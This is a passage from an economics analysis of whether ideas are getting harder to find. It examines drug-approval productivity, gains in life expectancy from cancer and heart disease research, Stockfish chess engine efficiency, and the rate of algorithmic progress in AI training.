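Comparing this series with Bloom and colleagues' data gives a rough check on whether the decline was steady. In their data, research productivity fell by 6.5% a year from 1970 to 2007, or about 7.5% a year in real dollars under the same assumption about wages. If productivity changed little between 2007 and 2010, a hundredfold fall since 1950 requires a decline of about 9% a year before 1970. The rate was therefore fairly steady, but probably somewhat faster in the first two decades.

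Tighter regulation could explain the difference. In 1962, after the thalidomide scandal, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment, which required companies to prove that a new drug works. The extra decline before 1970 is equivalent to a single drop of about 30% in research productivity, a small part of the hundredfold fall. It could also come from differences between the two sets of spending data.

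Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes for the long decline. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell still considers them broadly correct for the years up to 2010. The four causes affect different parts of the law of motion.

| Cause | How it works | Parameter most affected |
|---|---|---|
| "Better than the Beatles" | New drugs have to improve on a growing catalogue of good, cheap old ones | Beta |
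| "Cautious regulator" | Each scandal tightens the rules, which rarely loosen again | Theta |
| "Throw money at it" | Companies respond to problems by adding staff and money | Lambda |
| "Basic research brute-force bias" | Companies expect too much from molecular biology and from screening huge numbers of compounds | Theta |

The first cause is the closest to what economists call a diminishing-returns exponent, because it depends on how many good drugs already exist. Generics, cheap copies of drugs with expired patents, have grown from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% today. They leave little profit in improving treatments for diseases that already have good ones, so companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has a poor record. Scannell points out that this can happen even if ideas for new drugs are no harder to find.

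A steady decline could therefore result from a constant beta and a theta that kept falling as regulators grew stricter. The number of drugs per dollar is not enough to separate the effects of beta and theta.

### The reversal after 2007

Bloom and colleagues counted new molecular entities, which in their data include both chemical and biological drugs. They measured research effort by the wage-adjusted spending of members of PhRMA, the industry's trade association. Effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007 but then partly recovered, so the total fall by 2014 was 5-fold.

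| Period | Change in research productivity | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–2007 | Fell 11-fold | −6.5% |
| 2007–2014 | Rose 2.2-fold | +11% |
| 1970–2014 | Fell 5-fold | −3.5% |

Bloom and colleagues report only the last of these rates, which matches neither period because it averages 37 years of rapid decline with seven years of even faster recovery. The reported rate of decline would be almost twice as large if the data ended in 2007. Extending the pre-2007 trend would have predicted a 17-fold fall between 1970 and 2014, more than three times the actual fall.

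Chance is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. Yearly approvals between 2016 and 2025 had a standard deviation of about 22% of their average. If earlier approvals varied as much, the gap of almost 18 percentage points between the two rates has a standard error of about 5 points. That puts the gap at about 3.6 standard errors, above the threshold of roughly three for identifying a break when its date is chosen using the data. But 2007 was the low point of the series, and measuring from a low point exaggerates both the fall before it and the rise after it.

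Other researchers describe a milder change. According to *Journal Club*, from the venture-capital firm a16z, *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) by Michael Ringel and colleagues found that the cost of developing a drug had roughly stabilised after 2010. Scannell cites the same work and calls the improvement a modest uptick compared with the earlier fall in productivity.

### Whether the recovery lasted

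The number of new drugs approved each year roughly doubled after 2010 but has not risen much since the late 2010s. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) gives the annual figures.

| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 46 | 59 | 48 | 53 | 50 | 37 | 54 | 50 | 46 |

The average was about 46 in the first five years and 47 in the last five, while research spending kept rising. PhRMA's members spent an estimated $51.2 billion in 2014 (*PhRMA report says member companies invested $51.2 billion in R&D*, The Cancer Letter, 2015). They spent $71.4 billion in 2017 (*PhRMA members invested $71.4bn in R&D in 2017*, Life Sciences IP Review) and $102 billion in 2021 (*Pharma R&D spending in the US more than doubles in a decade*, Endpoints News).

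Between 2017 and 2021, spending rose by 43%, while approvals (averaged over three years around each date) rose by 10%. If skilled wages grew by 3% a year, research effort grew by about 6% a year and research productivity fell by 3% to 4% a year. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the data fit a flat trend or a return to the old decline, but do not easily fit a continuing rise of 11% a year.

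Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has "bumped around flat" since 2010. Research productivity could have followed such a path by rising for several years and then falling again. If theta shifted upward once, the old decline should eventually resume from a higher level, whereas a lasting fall in the exponent, beta, would make the decline permanently slower. The plateau in approvals since the late 2010s, while spending rose, fits a shift in theta slightly better, but the data are too noisy to rule out a change in beta.

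The time it takes to develop a drug makes the pattern even harder to interpret. Suppose that approvals depend on research done ten years earlier, and that research effort grew by 5% a year until 2007 and then stayed flat until 2014. Effort was growing during the research behind the 2007–2014 approvals, so research productivity rose by about 6% a year, instead of the 11% calculated without a lag. Effort was flat during the research behind the 2017–2021 approvals, so productivity rose by about 2% a year instead of falling. On these assumptions, productivity recovered more slowly but for longer, instead of rising sharply and then declining.

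The most recent figures are mixed. The 16 largest companies cut research spending from $165 billion in 2024 to $159.1 billion in 2025, according to BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Spend Drops 3.6% as Pipeline Prioritizations Take Shape*, and approvals fell too. IntuitionLabs, citing the consultancy Deloitte, reports that the average research cost per approved drug at 20 large companies rose from $2.23 billion to $2.67 billion. Yet those companies' expected return on research rose for the third year in a row, to 7.0%. Returns also depend on how much a drug sells, and Scannell thinks the new weight-loss and diabetes drugs have distorted the figures for the whole industry.

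The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 40 approvals by 11 September, and Hume (2026), in *Every breakthrough in medicine in 2026... so far*, counted 46 by mid-October. At that pace the year would end with about 58 approvals, close to the 2018 record of 59. That would be about one standard deviation above the recent average, so it would not be evidence of a second recovery.

Worldwide figures don't show a rising trend either. The health-data company IQVIA counted 388 new drugs launched somewhere in the world between 2021 and 2025, or about 78 a year. It counted 79 in 2025. Business Wire reported 80 launches for 2023 and 65 for 2024.

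### Better evidence about drug targets

A drug usually acts on a target, such as a protein that contributes to a disease. About 90% of the projects that reach human trials fail, often because the target matters less in patients than it did in mice or cells. Genetic evidence can help companies choose better targets. A protein is a more promising target if people who inherit a faulty version of its gene develop the disease.

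If companies chose targets better and the failure rate fell from 90% to 85%, the same number of projects would produce 50% more drugs. Scannell argues that the accuracy of the laboratory models used to choose drugs matters more than how many compounds a company can test. By his calculations, raising the correlation between a model's results and patients' results by 0.1 can help as much as screening a hundred times as many compounds.

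In *The endless frontier?* (2020), Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues followed 50,150 drug projects that began in the United States, Europe or Japan from 1990 onwards. They counted a project as a failure at a stage if it did not reach the next one within four years. Projects that entered a stage in 2010–2013 failed less often than those that did so in 2000–2009, and the difference was significant at every stage except phase III, the large final trials. Failure rates in human trials were still higher than in the 1990s.

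Pammolli and colleagues also looked for the years when the trend in failure rates changed, but their threshold for accepting a break was low. With 24 years of data, they accepted a new break if it let the model explain about 8 percentage points more of the variation. Fitting two lines instead of one to pure noise would usually do that, so their comparison between decades is better evidence.

The pattern across diseases partly supports the genetic explanation. In the early stages, the significant improvement was in cancer research, where doctors can often identify the mutation behind a patient's tumour. In phase III, failures became more common for drugs that act on the nervous system. Scannell likewise finds that genetics has helped most with rare diseases that have a simple genetic cause, and much less with common ones. But neither he nor Pammolli and colleagues estimate how many more drugs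 genetic evidence produced.

However, most projects that entered early trials between 2010 and 2013 could not have reached the market by 2014, so their lower failure rates explain little of the recovery in Bloom and colleagues' series. Those lower rates could have helped keep approvals high after 2014.

Choosing better targets raises theta in the law of motion. It would lower beta only if each success made the next easier to find, and Scannell's account suggests the reverse, because companies will eventually run out of diseases with simple genetic causes. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes success rates as steady across the industry, although programmes that used AI showed a promising benefit.

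### Biologics and rare diseases

Biologics, such as antibodies, are drugs made from living cells. They reach targets that chemical drugs could not, and a new field like this can raise theta while its easy discoveries last. But biologics cannot account for the whole increase in approvals. They made up 12 of the 46 drugs approved in 2025, and the other 34 exceed the 20 to 30 drugs of all kinds that the FDA approved in a typical year before 2010.

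The figure of 46 leaves out biologics approved by a separate FDA centre, including vaccines and gene therapies. Adding them raises the total for 2025 to 58. If companies are moving money into gene therapy, the usual ratio understates research productivity, because it includes the cost of that research but not its results.

Drugs for rare diseases account for more of the increase. In 2025, 23 of the 46 new drugs had orphan status, which the FDA gives to treatments for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. Without them, the total is 23, which is within the old range of 20 to 30, although that range also included some drugs for rare diseases.

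Scannell reports that Ringel and colleagues found fewer eligible patients per new drug as approvals rose. Pammolli and colleagues found that successful projects increasingly aimed at small groups of patients. If the number of drugs doubles while each can help half as many people, the number of people who could benefit does not change. An approval in 2025 is therefore not directly comparable to one in 1990. Having fewer eligible patients does not make a drug less valuable to each of them, and the first treatment for a fatal disease may be worth more than a tenth treatment for high blood pressure.

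The shift towards rare diseases therefore mainly changes what economists count. It can raise the number of drugs per dollar only while the share of drugs for rare diseases is growing. When that share levels off, any underlying decline should reappear, even if the exponent never changed.

### Easier routes to approval

The FDA has four main programmes that speed up the development or review of drugs for serious conditions, and 33 of the 46 drugs approved in 2025 used at least one. Some programmes make the review faster, while accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, before proving that patients live longer or feel better.

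A faster review only brings approvals forward. In 2025 the FDA began a pilot programme that aims to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. If every drug qualified, about nine months' worth of approvals, or roughly 35 drugs, would arrive early. The yearly number would then return to normal. Research productivity measured during the transition would appear to recover because of the faster reviews, not because of any change in research.

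Weaker requirements for evidence have a more lasting effect, because they make every later drug cheaper to develop. This shifts theta upward, the reverse of what happened in 1962. It also changes what a count of approvals measures, since each approval then carries less certainty that the drug works.

The "breakthrough therapy" designation, the best-known of the four programmes, came too late to start the recovery, because companies began using it around 2013, several years after the low point of 2007. It may have supported approvals later, since Pammolli and colleagues report that the FDA granted 33% of requests for it in 2013–2015 and 44% in 2016–2018. Faster reviews have not shortened the whole process. Roland reports that development took as long from start to finish in 2025 as in any other year of the past decade.

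### Changes in who does the research

The FDA's count of new drugs includes those from every company, but PhRMA's spending figures cover only its members. Small biotechnology firms have become more important as developers, and Pammolli and colleagues found that these firms are now as productive as large drug companies. If a growing share of approved drugs comes from firms outside PhRMA, the measured number of drugs per dollar rises even if research has not become more productive.

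This effect could be large. If PhRMA's members did 80% of the relevant research in 2007 and 60% in 2014, that alone would have raised measured research productivity by a third, which would account for about 4 of the 11 percentage points of yearly growth.

PhRMA's membership also changes. The association once removed 22 companies, about 42% of its members, when it began requiring members to spend a minimum share of their sales on research (Pink Sheet, *Putting The 'Big' Back In PhRMA*). Even for companies that remain, the survey excludes research that the foreign divisions of foreign-owned members do abroad, and mergers and acquisitions affected some of its figures (PhRMA, 2022).

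Acquisitions can distort spending figures in the opposite direction. BioSpace's *Undeterred by Political, Economic Headwinds, Pharma Ups R&D Investment in 2024* reports that Merck's stated research spending fell by 41% in 2024, to $17.9 billion. It fell mainly because the 2023 figure had included large deals, such as the $10.8 billion purchase of Prometheus Biosciences and $4 billion paid upfront for three cancer drugs. A purchase price reflects what a drug might earn rather than how many people worked on it. Counting it as research makes effort look too high, and if the data also include the smaller firm's own spending, some of the research is counted twice.

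The growth of Chinese research adds another mismatch. IQVIA reports that 30 of the drugs launched worldwide in 2025 were available only in China, so the FDA's count leaves them out. When an American company licenses a Chinese invention and brings it to the United States, the drug is counted, but most of the research behind it is not.

All these changes affect how research productivity is measured, so none is evidence about theta or beta. To remove their effects, economists would need a series that traces each drug back to everyone who worked on it, including those at firms that failed.

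### Drug counts and beta

Even a perfect count of drugs per researcher would not give a beta comparable with those for chips or crops, because approvals are yearly additions to an unknown level. Bloom and colleagues used the count itself as the output. This was cautious, because dividing it by a growing stock of drugs would have made research productivity fall even faster.

Converting counts of new drugs into a stock requires an arbitrary starting point, and the estimate of beta depends heavily on it. Suppose that companies introduced 25 drugs a year from 1970 to 2007, or 925 in total. If doctors had 500 useful drugs in 1970, the stock grew 2.9-fold. Research productivity, now measured as percentage growth of the stock, fell about 31-fold instead of 11-fold, and beta is 3.3. If doctors had 1,000 drugs in 1970, beta is 4.7.

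The stock would also give every drug equal weight. Bloom and colleagues note that only two or three of the drugs approved in a typical year become commercial successes. If that number stayed the same while approvals doubled, a stock weighted by sales would show a much smaller recovery.

The direction of the change is more informative than its size because, as with patents per researcher, no single exponent can explain both the fall before 2007 and the rise afterwards if theta is fixed. Shifts in theta and changes in what an approval represents can explain both, and there is better evidence for them than for a new exponent.

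## Deaths from cancer and heart disease

Counting drug approvals gives one that saves thousands of lives the same weight as one that saves a few. Partly for this reason, Bloom and colleagues also measured medical progress by the years of life that people gain when fewer die of cancer or heart disease. By this measure, the productivity of cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then fell.

### Years of life saved

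The measure multiplies three numbers:

years of life saved per person = share of deaths due to the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in the disease's death rate

The simplest case has two constant risks of death. If a disease kills 1% of people each year and everything else kills 3%, remaining life expectancy is 1/0.04, or 25 years. If the disease's death rate falls by 2%, the formula gives a gain of 1/4 × 25 × 0.02, or 0.125 years per person, which is 125 years per 1,000 people. Real risks rise with age, but James Vaupel and Vladimir Canudas-Romo showed that the formula still works with a correction, which is often small.

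Bloom and colleagues expressed the gains in years rather than as percentage growth because life expectancy rises roughly linearly, by about 1.8 years per decade in the United States since 1950. To measure the fall in death rates from cancer, they used deaths within five years of diagnosis among people aged 50 and over. For heart disease, they used the death rate of the whole population aged 55 to 64, because much of the improvement came from people never developing the disease.

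Research spending is hard to split by disease, so the measure of effort is the number of publications about each disease in PubMed, a database of medical research. A narrower count includes only publications about clinical trials, which test treatments on patients. Both counts treat a trial with 50 patients as equal to one with 5,000.

| | Rise in publications | Yearly fall in productivity per publication | Rise in trials | Yearly fall in productivity per trial |
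|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 0.6% | 14-fold | 5.1% |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 6.8% | 16-fold | 10.1% |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 3.7% | 24-fold | 7.2% |

The summary table in the same working paper gives 5.7% for all cancers per trial and 6.1% for breast cancer per publication, but the figures above match the total falls the paper reports.

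For all cancers combined, the result depends most on whether research effort is measured by publications or by trials. Trials grew four times as much as publications, either because researchers moved into trials or because PubMed's staff labelled them more thoroughly. The yearly gain in life from cancer research almost tripled between 1975 and 2006, so research productivity fell under both measures only because effort grew even faster. The yearly gain hardly changed for heart disease and fell by more than a quarter for breast cancer.

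### The rise and fall in cancer research

The gain from lower cancer mortality rose from roughly 20 years of life per 1,000 people in 1975 to more than 100 around 1990, then dropped to about 60 in the 2000s. Productivity per trial peaked earlier because the number of trials was growing fast. Each trial saved more than 8 years of life per 100,000 people in 1985 but just over 1 in 2006, a decline of about 10% a year. Since productivity fell only 4.8-fold in total from 1975, it must have risen by roughly 5% a year in the first decade. The average decline of 5.1% a year therefore combines an early rise with a later, steeper fall.

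Research productivity for breast cancer fell even more steeply, from around 16 years of life saved per trial in the mid-1980s to less than one in 2006. By 2006 it was down 22.6-fold from its 1975 level, and it had risen before it fell, so the decline from the mid-1980s averaged at least 15% a year.

As with drug approvals, no single value of beta can explain both the rise and the fall if theta is fixed. With lambda at one or less, beta must be negative to explain the rise, because effort was growing, and positive to explain the shrinking gains after 1990.

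Ideas could become easier to find before they become harder, as Bloom and colleagues suggested, without any change in how research works. This would happen if the gain from each trial were proportional to the progress already made multiplied by the progress still possible. When researchers have achieved 10% of what is possible, the product is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. It rises to 0.25 at the halfway point and falls back to 0.09 at 90%. An economist who fitted the law of motion to this field would find a negative beta in the first half and a positive one in the second. With data from only the first half, the economist would forecast that research would keep getting more productive.

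Delays between research and treatment could also produce a rise and fall. Lichtenberg notes in *The impact of biomedical innovation on cancer mortality* that, in many case studies, research evidence has taken a long time to reach clinical practice. But as with farm research, a delay changes the shape of the trend only if research effort grew unevenly.

Suppose gains in a given year are proportional to the number of trials ten years earlier, and that trials grew by 12% a year until 1975 and by 5% a year over the next decade. Gains would then grow by 12% a year from 1975 to 1985, and measured productivity would rise by 7% a year, even though each trial was no more useful than before. Measured productivity would stop rising in 1985, and would fall only if the growth of trials sped up again.

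### Earlier diagnosis

Screening can raise the five-year survival rate without helping anyone live longer. A man who dies of cancer at 73 counts as a five-year survivor if screening found it at 67, but not if he was diagnosed at 70. Screening also finds tumours that would never have caused harm, and counting the patients who have them raises the survival rate too.

Prostate cancer is the clearest example. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a surge in diagnoses in the early 1990s, when doctors adopted a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Five-year survival rose from 68% in 1975–1977 to 97% in 1995–1997, but the death rate from prostate cancer kept rising until 1993. If prostate cancer made up a sixth of all diagnoses throughout this period, about its share today, it accounts for roughly 5 of the 14 percentage points by which survival from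 all cancers improved. The PSA surge came too late to explain much of the rise in research productivity before the mid-1980s, but it could help explain why gains peaked around 1990. Mammography, which spread during the 1980s, fits the earlier dates better.

Survival by stage helps show how much of the improvement came from earlier diagnosis. The next table uses all-age figures from Siegel and colleagues. Its last two columns convert survival into a mortality rate, as Bloom and colleagues did, by taking minus the logarithm of the share who survive.

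| Cancer at diagnosis | Survival, 1975–77 | Survival, 1995–97 | Survival, 2015–21 | Yearly fall in mortality, first interval | Yearly fall in mortality, second interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 49% | 63% | 70% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Only where it began | 84% | 88% | 92% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Spread nearby | 51% | 54% | 69% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Spread to distant organs | 16% | 17% | 35% | 0.2% | 2.4% |

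Progress slowed by almost half for all patients together but sped up within every stage. In the first interval, survival rose by at most 4 percentage points within any stage but by 14 overall, so most of the overall improvement came from a change in which cancers doctors found and how early.

Research productivity looks considerably different when cancers are separated by stage. Between the midpoints of the two intervals, 1986 and 2007, the number of cancer trials would have risen about sixfold at its average growth rate. On that estimate, productivity per trial fell about elevenfold for all stages together and about fivefold for cancers that had not spread. It barely fell for cancers that had spread nearby, and it more than doubled for those that had reached distant organs. The last result is rough because it depends on a difference of one percentage point in the first interval, but it is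 hard to reconcile with a collapse in the productivity of research on advanced cancer.

Better scans may have made the later improvement look larger than it was. When a scan reveals a small distant tumour, doctors move the patient from the "nearby" group to the "distant" group. The patient was probably among the sickest in the first group and is among the healthiest in the second, so average survival rises in both. Research on screening is also medical research, though, and screening does help some people live longer by finding their cancers early.

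### Smoking and the death rate

The death rate from cancer in the whole population avoids the problems with survival after diagnosis, but it shows a very different history. According to Siegel and colleagues, it rose by 0.5% a year from 1975 to 1991, then fell by 1.0% a year until 2001 and by 1.5% a year from 2001 to 2023. The death rate was therefore still rising in the mid-1980s, when cancer research was supposedly at its most productive.

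Smoking is the main reason. Lung cancer deaths rose by 3.0% a year in the late 1970s and by 1.8% a year in the 1980s because of cigarettes smoked decades earlier. The share of Americans who smoke fell from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023, and lung cancer deaths eventually fell too. Bloom and colleagues' measure largely avoids this problem because it counts only people who already have cancer. Smoking can still affect it slightly, because lung cancer has a low survival rate, so a change in its share of diagnoses changes the average.

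Neither measure isolates the effect of research, so the rise in cancer research productivity before 1985 is weak evidence that beta was ever negative. The steepness of the later fall is also doubtful.

### Cancer deaths since 2006

Research productivity began to decline in the mid-1980s and probably kept declining after Bloom and colleagues' series ends in 2006, but more slowly. In the two decades after 1985, productivity fell both because research effort grew and because the gains shrank. Since 2001 the cancer death rate has fallen at a constant pace, so productivity has fallen only about as fast as research effort has grown. That would be 8.5% a year if the number of trials kept growing at its earlier average rate, or 4% if publications are the better measure of effort.

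The latest figures fit the same trend. The age-adjusted cancer death rate fell by 1.7% in 2024 (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *Mortality in the United States, 2024*).

Total cancer deaths have fallen steadily, but progress against most cancers other than lung cancer has slowed. Lung cancer deaths fell by 4.1% a year from 2013 to 2023. Lung cancer causes about a fifth of cancer deaths, so it accounts for roughly 0.9 of the 1.5 percentage points by which the total fell each year. Deaths from all other cancers together fell by only about 0.8% a year, compared with more than 1.5% in the early 2000s, when lung cancer deaths were falling more slowly than cancer deaths overall.

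Part of this slowdown has little to do with research. The decline in prostate cancer deaths slowed from 3.5% a year to 0.6% after 2012, when a government panel recommended against PSA screening for all men. Siegel and colleagues suggest that rising numbers of prostate and breast cancer cases may also have contributed.

Immunotherapy, which helps a patient's immune system attack a tumour, clearly improved outcomes in melanoma, a skin cancer. The melanoma death rate did not change between 1988 and 2013. It then fell by 5.9% a year until 2017, after immunotherapy and other new treatments for advanced disease arrived, but by only 1.2% a year from 2017 to 2023. This pattern looks more like a temporary rise in theta than a lasting fall in beta.

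The new treatments also helped patients with lung cancer, but they did not cause a detectable break in the trend of the overall cancer death rate. Siegel and colleagues used a program to search for changes in the trend and found none after 2001. According to an earlier report, AuntMinnie's *NCI reports downward trend in U.S. cancer deaths*, cancer death rates fell by 2.1% a year from 2015 to 2019, and the decline had been accelerating since 2001. That acceleration no longer appears in the trend fitted to data through 2023, much as some of the breaks in US productivity growth disappeared when the sample changed.

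### Heart disease

The yearly gain in life from falling heart disease deaths rose and fell several times between 1968 and 2011, without a large overall trend. A constant exponent can't easily explain these rises and falls either. A series of new treatments could, if each added to progress only while doctors were adopting it, just as hybrid corn added to yield growth only while farmers were adopting it.

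Bloom and colleagues' series for heart disease ends just as progress was stalling. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Heart Disease Deaths* gives an age-adjusted death rate of 182.8 per 100,000 people in 2009, 170.5 in 2012 and 161.5 in 2019. The yearly decline slowed from 2.3% in 2009–2012 to 0.8% in 2012–2019. The rate rose during the pandemic, then fell to 162.1 in 2023 and 157.6 in 2024, according to Xu and colleagues. From 2012 to 2024, it fell by less than 0.7% a year. Even if research effort had not grown after 2012, research productivity over those years would have been less than a third of its 2009–2012 level.

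The 2025 figures do not yet show whether the recent improvement continued. Tsai (2026), in *Provisional Data*, reports 694,708 deaths from heart disease, 1.6% more than in 2024. But the number of deaths can rise in a growing and ageing population even when the risk of dying from it falls at each age.

Middle-aged people fared worse. AARP's *Heart Disease Deaths Rise for U.S. Adults, CDC Says* reports that the death rate from heart disease at ages 45 to 64 fell by 22% between 1999 and 2011, then rose by 4% by 2017. If the rate at ages 55 to 64 changed in the same way, years of life saved became negative after 2011, and so did research productivity.

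No value of beta can produce that result, because a higher beta slows progress but cannot make medical knowledge raise the death rate. The cause must lie at least partly outside research, and obesity and diabetes are plausible candidates. *Heart Disease Mortality in the United States 1970 to 2022* (2025) found that deaths from heart disease fell overall, but that mortality rose by 106% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure and by 450% for irregular heartbeats. Some of these patients may have lived long enough to develop such conditions because doctors had become better at treating heart attacks. The stall after 2011 is therefore poor evidence that beta rose, although calculating beta from the death rate alone would show a sharp rise.

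## Chess engines, AI training methods and solved mathematics problems

The open-source chess engine Stockfish provides unusually clean data because a chess program on a given computer gets stronger only when someone improves the program, whereas death rates change for many reasons besides research. The data cover only 2013 to 2024, but they include 255 measurements of playing strength and daily figures for research effort. Erdil and colleagues fitted the law of motion to these data with the method they had used for US TFP.

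### From playing strength to efficiency

Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Erdil and colleagues converted these points into software efficiency, which is how much less computation a new version needs to play as well as an old one. Stockfish's developers had already estimated how many points the engine gains from faster hardware, which gives the formula

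efficiency gain = exp(Elo gain / 143)

A gain of 99 points counts as a doubling of efficiency, because the old version would need a computer twice as fast to play that well. If the constant were 100 instead of 143, the estimate of beta would be 30% lower and the estimate of r 43% higher.

Research effort here means the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, a network of computers that tries out proposed changes to the engine. This measure counts computing rather than people, and leaves out useful research done outside the project.

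| | Best estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

According to these estimates, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by 31%, and each doubling of efficiency slows later progress by 28%. The hypothesis that testing has no effect can be rejected (p = 0.004), whereas the equivalent hypothesis could not be rejected using the US data. The estimates don't prove that tests cause progress, because people may run more tests when the engine looks promising. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this.

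Dividing efficiency growth by testing growth is a common shortcut for estimating r, but it works only when efficiency growth has settled at its long-run rate. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.825. With the fitted value, a 23% yearly increase in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, so its growth rate should have been falling, by roughly 17% of its own value each year at the average rates.

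### The neural network of 2020

In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network, NNUE, to evaluate positions, and the engine's efficiency jumped. The law of motion could account for this jump in three ways, each giving a different forecast for the following years.

| What changed in 2020 | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only the level of efficiency, A | Slower, because further gains are harder to find from a higher level |
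| Theta, because neural networks made all later work more productive | Faster at first, then fading |
| Beta, because each gain now makes the next one less difficult than before | Slows less with each further gain |

Erdil and colleagues treat the jump as the first of these. Most statistical models assume that random disturbances follow a bell curve, which makes such a jump almost impossible and can bias the estimated exponents. They instead used a stable Lévy process, which mixes small random fluctuations with rare large jumps. The same theta, beta and lambda then apply to the whole period, with the neural network treated as an unusually lucky draw from that process.

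This sensibly keeps one event from distorting the exponents, but it assumes that they were constant without testing this. Jumps as large as the one in 2020 are uncommon even in simulations of the fitted model. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model only to earlier data, the disturbances looked close to a bell curve, so a forecaster in 2019 would have given such a jump almost no chance. For the same reason, they made sure that the jump fell in the first 80% of the data when they tested the model on the last 20%.

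The date the neural network was introduced is known independently of the data, so a researcher could compare the exponents before and after 2020 without the statistical penalty for searching for a break. Erdil and colleagues did not do this, but their standard errors indicate roughly what such a test could detect. By the rule used for US TFP, splitting the series in half doubles the standard errors, to about 0.13 for a change in beta and 0.30 for a change in r. The test would have even odds of detecting a change in beta of about 0.26, which is more than half of beta's value, or a change in r of 0.6.

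### Other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other kinds of software, measuring effort by the number of authors who published on each subject. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and its efficiency here is measured by how much experience the program needs. SAT solvers look for ways to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints.

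| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | r (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

Each estimate combines a single average rate of progress with a very broad initial guess about the exponents. None can show a change over time, because each averages the early and late years together. Some of the averages are also rough. The one for SAT solvers combines a finding that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling for chips.

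The separate exponents are very uncertain, with a 90% range for beta in computer vision of 0.2 to 4.1. The median estimates of r are all above one, unlike Stockfish's, but three of the four ranges include values well below one.

### How fast AI training becomes more efficient

For AI models, economists usually define efficiency by the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Individual tests of ability are a poor basis for a long series, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 tests of 179 models into one scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then estimated efficiency in three steps:

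1. They took three families of Meta's LLaMA models, whose members differ in size but share the same training method, and measured how much ability rises with computation. On average, ability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computation.
2. They subtracted the effect of computation from the scores of the best models. The remainder, which they attribute to better methods, rose by 0.297 units a year.
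3. They converted that rise into computation. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the computation needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold each year.

The uncertainty ranges from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year, and most of it comes from the first step. The central estimate is 4-fold or 5-fold a year using either of the two older LLaMA families, but 20-fold using LLaMA 3.1. Measurements of algorithmic progress were still not much firmer in February 2026, when METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) listed them as one of two key uncertainties in its forecast.

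Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper problem in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*: a method's advantage can depend on the scale of training. They compared the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the transformer's advantage grew without any new discovery.

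Efficiency measured against an LSTM can therefore rise without any research. Suppose the transformer's advantage grows with the cube root of computation, and developers use 4.1 times as much computation each year, the historical trend for notable models. With no new research, efficiency would still rise 1.6-fold a year when measured against an LSTM, but wouldn't rise when measured against an older transformer. If spending on computation later grew more slowly, progress against the LSTM would slow too, and an economist could mistake the slowdown for a rise in beta.

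### Transformers and reasoning models

The record is too short to compare exponents before and after either of the two big changes in AI methods, which were the switch to transformers, introduced in 2017, and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data. An earlier estimate put the gain in language models' efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, and only about five of those years came before the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct this gain from individual innovations and could account for a factor of 3,360. The two big changes made up 88% of that factor on a logarithmic scale. The other innovations they tested had small effects, mostly less than a factor of two each.

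This series consists mainly of two events, which are too few to estimate a separate exponent for each era. Stockfish's record also has jumps, but here they make up most of the progress, and there are far fewer measurements between them.

Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models began to rise faster in April 2024, going from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This was several months before the arrival, in late 2024, of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But with the same method they also detected accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that had none, and the measured increase of 1.95 times fell just short of the twofold increase they required. Kwa and colleagues, whose work they cite, found a similar change in the length of tasks that models can complete. The doubling time for that length may have fallen from seven months to four in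 2024.

Even if the acceleration is real, it does not show which parameter changed. Ability also rises because developers train larger models, which contributed about 0.25 units a year over the whole period. If that contribution was steady, better methods contributed 0.10 units a year before the break and 0.44 after it, so yearly efficiency gains rose from about 1.8-fold to 13-fold. A rise in theta, a fall in beta or faster growth in research effort could explain this increase. Part of it may also come from reasoning models using more computation to answer each question, rather than from more efficient training.

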